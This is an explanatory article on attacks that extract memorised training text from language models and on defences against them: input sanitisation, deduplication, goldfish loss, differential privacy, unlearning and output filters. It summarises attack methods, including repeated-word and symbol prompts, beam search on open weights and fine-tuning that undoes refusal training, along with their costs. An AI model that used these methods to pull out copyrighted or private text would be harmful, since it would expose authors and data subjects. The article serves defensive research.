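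The attack is also expensive, and it requires the book itself because the summaries are made from it. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 at discounted rates, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. The attack produces only fragments, which a reader would need the original to put in order, so there are easier ways to get a book such as *Coraline*. The experiment is more relevant to disputes over whether a model contains a copy, and to a company whose fine-tuned writing assistant may print an author's sentences without being asked to.

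No comparable tests of models released in 2026 appear to have come out yet. The newest model in these book experiments dates from 2025.

### When the attacker holds the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip every input check described so far. They can also use methods that commercial services do not offer, such as beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of one. Researchers had used beam search and a short opening from the book to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Extracting books from production language models*. That paper's own experiments on commercial models could not use beam search because the services did not support it.

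Alignment gives little protection once the weights are public. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. Coverage reached 92.0% for the base model, with a longest verbatim run of 2,680 words. It fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after Meta's instruction training, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. These percentages include the five-word matches that Cooper objects to, but no model could reproduce 2,680 consecutive words of a book from a summary. Meta also published the base model, so an attacker does not need to reverse the later training.

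Sanitisation can still be useful for open-weight models. A hospital might fine-tune one on its own records and offer it to staff through a website. Outsiders can download the original model but not the hospital's version, so they can reach the records it memorised only through the website, and the checks there matter. Breitenbach and Wood warn that organisations in this position have to supply their own defences, because the filters that OpenAI added protect only OpenAI's services. They also say that repeated-token attacks carry over to many popular open models. A filter on one website cannot protect text that Llama memorised before its release, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

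### The cost of false alarms

Stricter rules catch more attacks, but they also block more legitimate messages from people whose work looks like an attack. Five of the eight characters in the JSON record `{"id":7}` are symbols, as are five of the eleven in the LaTeX formula `\frac{a}{b}`. A rule that rejects messages consisting mainly of symbols will block the JSON record, and a slightly stricter one will block both. Perplexity filters have a similar problem with less common languages and scripts, because a scoring model trained on little Amharic or Khmer will predict ordinary sentences in those languages poorly.

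How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that a service receives a million honest messages and 100 extraction attempts a day, and that a tenth of the honest messages contain code, data files, formulas or less common scripts. Suppose also that the filter rejects 90% of the attempts, 5% of those messages and 0.5% of the other honest messages. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic.

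| Kind of message | Sent per day | Share rejected | Rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in common languages | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| Code, data files, formulas, less common scripts | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Extraction attempts | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The filter rejects about 106 honest messages for each attack it stops. More than half of those honest messages come from the tenth of users' messages that contain technical text or less common scripts. On average, a programmer who sends twenty such messages a day has one rejected every day, while someone who sends twenty a day in plain English has one rejected every ten days.

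Catching more attacks would hardly change this. If the filter caught all 100 attempts, they would still make up only about 1% of rejections. For half of the rejections to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one honest message in about 11,000. Measured rates are much higher. Jain and colleagues found that a perplexity filter rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average. At that rate the imaginary service would refuse 63,000 honest messages a day, or 700 for each attempt it stopped.

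The calculation counts every alarm as a refusal, but a provider could instead shorten a long run of symbols and answer the message, or send flagged messages to a second check. If that check were equally good at catching attacks, wrongly rejected 5% of honest messages and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reject 475 honest messages and 81 attacks, so about one rejection in seven would be a real attack.

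Counting alarms per account works better still, because bulk extraction needs many messages. If the filter flags an attacker's prompt 90% of the time, the attacker will trigger ten alarms in about eleven messages. For the programmer with twenty messages a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of ten alarms in one day is below one in ten million if the alarms are independent. Often they won't be, since someone who pastes the same kind of data file all afternoon may trigger the same rule each time. An attacker can also spread messages over many accounts. Even so, a provider that acts on patterns of use can keep its rules sensitive while refusing fewer people.

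### What sanitising is still worth

Encoding typed markers as plain text rejects no input, so the false-alarm calculations do not apply to it. It completely removes the control-token fault and mostly requires a single change to the software that prepares messages.

Checking a message for repetition, by counting identical tokens or by compressing it to see how far it shrinks, also takes a tiny amount of computing compared with running a language model. Neither method needs access to the weights or a second model.

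Input sanitisation makes bulk extraction more expensive. On gpt-3.5-turbo, an attacker who could no longer ask the model to repeat a word, and had to prompt it with short snippets from Wikipedia instead, would need roughly 150 times as much output to get the same amount of training text. If the price per token and the share of new passages stayed the same, the 27,171 passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted for $200 would cost about $30,000. That would deter a curious customer and many criminals, but perhaps not a competitor or a party to a lawsuit.

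Filtering repeated words makes that attack more expensive, but an attacker can still extract training data more cheaply by fine-tuning the same model if the provider lets any customer do so. The same team's fine-tuning experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo cost $3 and extracted memorised text at a much higher rate than the repeated-word attack.

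## Defences in training and at the output

Input sanitisation leaves memorised text in the weights. A developer can also reduce what the model memorises, train a finished model to withhold or forget text, or check each reply before the user sees it. Most of these measures take more effort than encoding a typed marker as plain text, but several still work when the attacker's prompt looks harmless.

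### Removing repeated text

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence appeared in the training data of several models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and how often the models generated it. A sequence that appeared ten times was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the generation rate at every level of repetition.

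Kandpal and colleagues leave open why duplicated text leaks disproportionately often, but part of the reason may be that a model reproduces a 50-token passage only if it picks the right token fifty times in a row. If extra copies raise the probability of each right token from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of the whole passage rises about 360-fold, from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 194. For the same reason, deleting nine copies out of ten cuts leakage by much more than nine tenths, which makes removing duplicates worthwhile.

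Finding the copies is harder than it sounds. C4, a large web collection, had already been through one round of cleaning, yet Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations in it 61,036 times. They built two tools. One uses a suffix array, the kind of index with which Nasr and colleagues later searched for ChatGPT's leaks, to find and cut any repeated run of 50 tokens. The other looks for documents that are nearly alike. It treats each document as a set of overlapping five-token sequences and defines the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a method called MinHash compares small samples from each set and flags a pair with probability

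*1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰*

The chance that a pair is flagged is about 0.04% at a similarity of 0.5, 30% at 0.7, and 99.5% at 0.8. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Kandpal and colleagues counted longer passages in the output of models from the same project and found a twentyfold reduction. The cleaned datasets were up to 19% smaller, so training cost less, and the models predicted new text at least as well.

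Developers still remove duplicated text from training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching for exact copies, then using MinHash, then comparing texts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The process deletes some text wrongly in exchange for speed.

Removing exact copies from training data does less to reduce memorisation when near-copies remain. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them in the training data of four small models. They measured memorisation by how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities that it had seen a passage. A version with ten tokens replaced contributed at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times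 as much. In SlimPajama, a public collection whose makers had removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies within ten edits. If the ratio of 0.6 holds at that scale, those near-copies contribute as much as 1,800 exact ones, and deleting only the exact copies would leave most of the effect.

### Leaving text out altogether

Developers also delete personal data and text that they have no permission to use. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a family of open models from Swiss universities, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They filtered out personal information and removed the text of every website that had blocked AI crawlers, including copies collected before the block. Respecting the blocks removed about 8% of their English web text (from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion) and 4% of the multilingual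 text. They filtered the data before training because anyone who holds the weights can reverse safeguards added later.

A model may still reproduce a document that was deleted from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested filters that drop every training sequence sharing a run of *n* tokens with a protected text, and found that models could sometimes complete the text anyway. A smaller *n* removes more partial copies, but also more unrelated writing.

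Developers can probably prevent more leakage from books by choosing their sources carefully than by cleaning web pages. Liu and colleagues searched more than 8 trillion tokens of web text for the passages that their fine-tuned models had copied. They did not find about 61% of the passages, or 90% of those longer than 150 words, but 80 of the 81 test books appear in pirated collections. The models had therefore probably trained on complete books, and leaving those collections out would have prevented most of the long copies.

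### Skipping some tokens during training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is normally the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the average:

*loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)*

*Gᵢ* is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that the rule skips, and |*G*| is the number that count. Suppose a text contains the door code 4719 as four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.5, and the rule skips the "1":

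*ordinary loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 + 0.69) / 4 = 1.27; goldfish loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92*

The model still reads the "1" as context for the "9", but it isn't trained to predict the "1". When it later recites the code, it has to guess that digit, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the memorised sequence.

The rule must skip the same tokens in every copy of a text, or the model would learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore base the choice on the preceding 50 tokens. A hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number, maps those 50 tokens to an entry in a fixed table, and the rule skips the next token for 2% of entries. In a 500-token passage, it skips about ten tokens.

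To test this at full scale, Apertus's developers inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into its 15 trillion tokens of training data, some of them 128 times. They then gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and measured how much of the next 500 tokens the output reproduced in order. Both models scored about 0.18, the same as for passages they had never seen. No version of Apertus was trained with the ordinary loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the two losses in a smaller training run. After 128 exposures, a model with 8 billion parameters trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while a model trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

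The protection fails when copies differ slightly. An extra line break changes the hash, so the model can learn from one version the token that it skipped in another. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. Famous books are also the easiest to extract with ordinary requests.

Short passages are less safe than the 500-token test suggests. At a skipping rate of 2%, a passage of 50 tokens, the usual threshold for a leak, has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no skipped token, in which case it would get no protection.

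A developer can skip more tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports skipping half the tokens while continuing to train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Exact copying fell to about the level for unseen text, though it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised the skipped tokens in its original training. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) found that heavier skipping reduces copying further but makes the model worse at predicting text. The paper's own method, TokenSwap, needs no change to training and did about as well as skipping one token in three.

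Hernández-Cano and colleagues found no loss of quality when they left 2% of tokens out of the goldfish loss. Their goldfish model with 8 billion parameters beat an otherwise identical model trained with the standard loss on nearly every test. But both models had trained on only 83 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the goldfish model scored 27% and the standard model 25%, which is the score expected from guessing, so the comparison could hardly have detected a loss of factual knowledge.

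Pre-training with this loss does not protect private data that a company adds later. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measured memorisation of fine-tuning data at 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B and 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Applying the goldfish loss during fine-tuning reduced the averages for the tested models to between 4% and 8%, but also somewhat reduced task performance. A penalty aimed at short repeated sequences did better on every model but one.

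### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one example, and let *M* be the training procedure. For any set *S* of possible models,

*P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ*

A small ε and a tiny δ mean that the outcome would have been almost as likely without the example.

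Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, under this guarantee from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Since *e*² is about 7.4, an attack that would succeed one time in a billion against a model trained without a particular record could succeed at most about 7.5 times in a billion against a model trained with it.

At each step, the training software limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined update. The noise obscures the effect of individual examples, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share. Very large batches, about 518,000 examples per step, keep the noise small relative to the update.

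The team then took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original. None of the outputs matched exactly or came within 10% by edit distance. Every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee showed some memorisation.

VaultGemma's protection against leakage greatly reduces its performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a description, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. Its developers judge it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

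VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats each repeat as a separate example. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the bound grows from *e*² to *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too weak to be useful. A developer who wants this protection therefore also needs to remove duplicates. Differential privacy applied only in fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private gives a false sense of security.

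Later fine-tuning cannot undo the guarantee unless the new data contains the protected text. Removing duplicates and skipping tokens also remain effective, because fine-tuning cannot recover a passage that the weights never stored. It can still expose passages that the model memorised despite these measures.

### Teaching a finished model to hold back

A developer can add examples of odd input to the later stages of training. In these examples, the model would respond to 200 closing braces by asking what the user wants, and to "repeat this word forever" by printing the word a few dozen times and stopping. Such examples are easy to produce, and a model trained on them can still answer a programmer whose message contains a long line of hyphens, which a fixed limit on repeated characters would block. Bai and colleagues did not test this idea, but Llama 2-Chat's resistance to symbols and repeated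 words suggests that it could work. The patch to a model's sink neurons needs no training, but it only addresses repetition.

Refusal training is the easiest defence to undo, as shown by the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4 and on models that had refused to quote novels. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break a model's safety training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, and leave that to safeguards added by whoever runs the model. Refusal training is still worth having on a closed service that does not offer fine-tuning.

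### Removing named passages

Unlearning tries to remove specific text from a trained model. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so the model becomes less likely to produce the passage. The same weights are also used for other text, and *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) notes that such methods typically make the model worse. They also require someone to list the passages to remove, which is practical for a court order about one book but not for thousands of email signatures that nobody knows are in the model.

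A list of texts to remove has to include their variants. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-duplicate of a training text counts as training data, because the model has seen its content. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) describes a way to measure how much of a song or book appears in a large indexed corpus. Starting at each word, software finds the longest run of five or more words that also occurs in the corpus, then computes the share of the work that these runs cover. If the share is high, deleting one copy would leave much of the text in other documents.

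*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* describes a method that needs no list of passages to forget. It trains a model on text that the model itself wrote from only a start-of-text marker. Verbatim recall fell and the model's abilities improved, perhaps because the common patterns in that text displaced individual passages. However, the developer cannot choose what the model forgets. The method is also risky for models such as OLMo 3, which copies long stretches of training data when it has no prompt, because training on that output could reinforce the copies unless someone removes them first.

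After unlearning, a model may stop producing a passage but still retain it. A fair test would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated writing and then prompt it for the passage again, as Liu and colleagues did with alignment.

### Checking the reply

An output filter compares the text a model generates with a collection of protected text. It does not use the prompt, so the check is the same whether the prompt was a row of braces, fifty copies of "poem" or an ordinary question.

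*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a fast way to detect quotations from a protected corpus in a model's output. Software stores every 25-character string of the corpus in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. To store a string, it computes several hashes of it and switches on the bits at those positions. To look a string up, it checks whether all of its bits are on. A stored string always passes this check, but an unrelated string occasionally passes by chance. A 60-character quotation contains 36 overlapping 25-character strings, and the software merges the 36 consecutive hits into one quotation. The provider can then block the reply or have the model reword it.

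A filter that looks for long exact matches misses near-copies. For the *Great Gatsby* sentence that Llama 1 13B could end with an ellipsis, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined probability of the exact ending and two slightly altered ones at 0.358. The exact ending accounts for two fifths of that, so a filter for exact matches would miss most of these copies. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero and the chance of a near-copy was above 0.85. Among Wikipedia passages, 2.57% could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B when near-copies counted, and 1.42% when only exact copies did.

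The filter cannot store every variant of a passage, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Matching shorter strings helps, since a changed word affects only the strings that overlap it and the 25-character filter can still catch the text on either side. However, shorter strings also match more everyday phrases. *Extracting books from production language models* describes a way to find altered copies after the text has been generated. The method joins matching blocks separated by gaps of no more than two words, discards results shorter than 20 words, joins the rest across gaps of up to ten words, and keeps only those of at least 100 words. A filter that worked this way would have to hold back part of each reply until it could judge the whole stretch.

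A filter also misses copied text that is not in its collection. One built from public web pages would miss the 61% of copied book passages that Liu and colleagues could not find on the web. One built from the training set would catch them, but anyone who noticed a blocked reply could infer that the text was in that set. Filters also block legitimate quotations, such as software licences and Bible verses, unless the provider makes exceptions.

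Such filters reduce leaks but do not stop them all. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower scores to output filters, which kept working after fine-tuning because they run on Google's servers, but the model still reproduced long stretches of *Sapiens*.

### What developers and courts have measured

Google and Meta have published memorisation tests for several of their models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) finds roughly 24 times as many near-copies of training text as exact ones, and reports no personal information in the memorised output. If replies to users had the same mix, a filter that required an exact 50-token match would catch only about one memorised passage in 25.

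*Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports figures for ordinary use from the lawsuit that news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%, and the publishers' own experts arrived at similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also attacked the models deliberately with more than 250 million prompts, using non-public models and settings unavailable to ordinary customers, and extracted partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. These counts cover news articles and are weak evidence about leakage of personal data or novels.

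### Each defence against four leaks

The table compares the defences against four leaks that earlier experiments demonstrated. Many entries are inferences from how each defence works, because no experiment has tested every combination. The column on templates covers the case where the attacker runs the model and wants its fine-tuning data.

| Defence | Repeated words | Symbol strings | Template tokens on open weights | Ordinary request for a famous book |
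|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | blocks most | blocks long runs, misses mixtures | no effect | no effect |
| Removing duplicates | less to leak | less to leak | helps if applied to fine-tuning data | weak, because near-copies remain |
| Goldfish loss | breaks up long passages | breaks up long passages | helps if used in fine-tuning | weak for much-copied works |
| Differential privacy | strong for text that occurs once | strong for text that occurs once | strong if used in fine-tuning | weak, because copies add up |
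| Training on odd input | probably strong | probably strong | no effect | no effect |
| Unlearning | named passages only | named passages only | named passages only | possible, but may not last |
| Output filter | stops exact copies | stops exact copies | no effect | stops exact copies, misses some near-copies |
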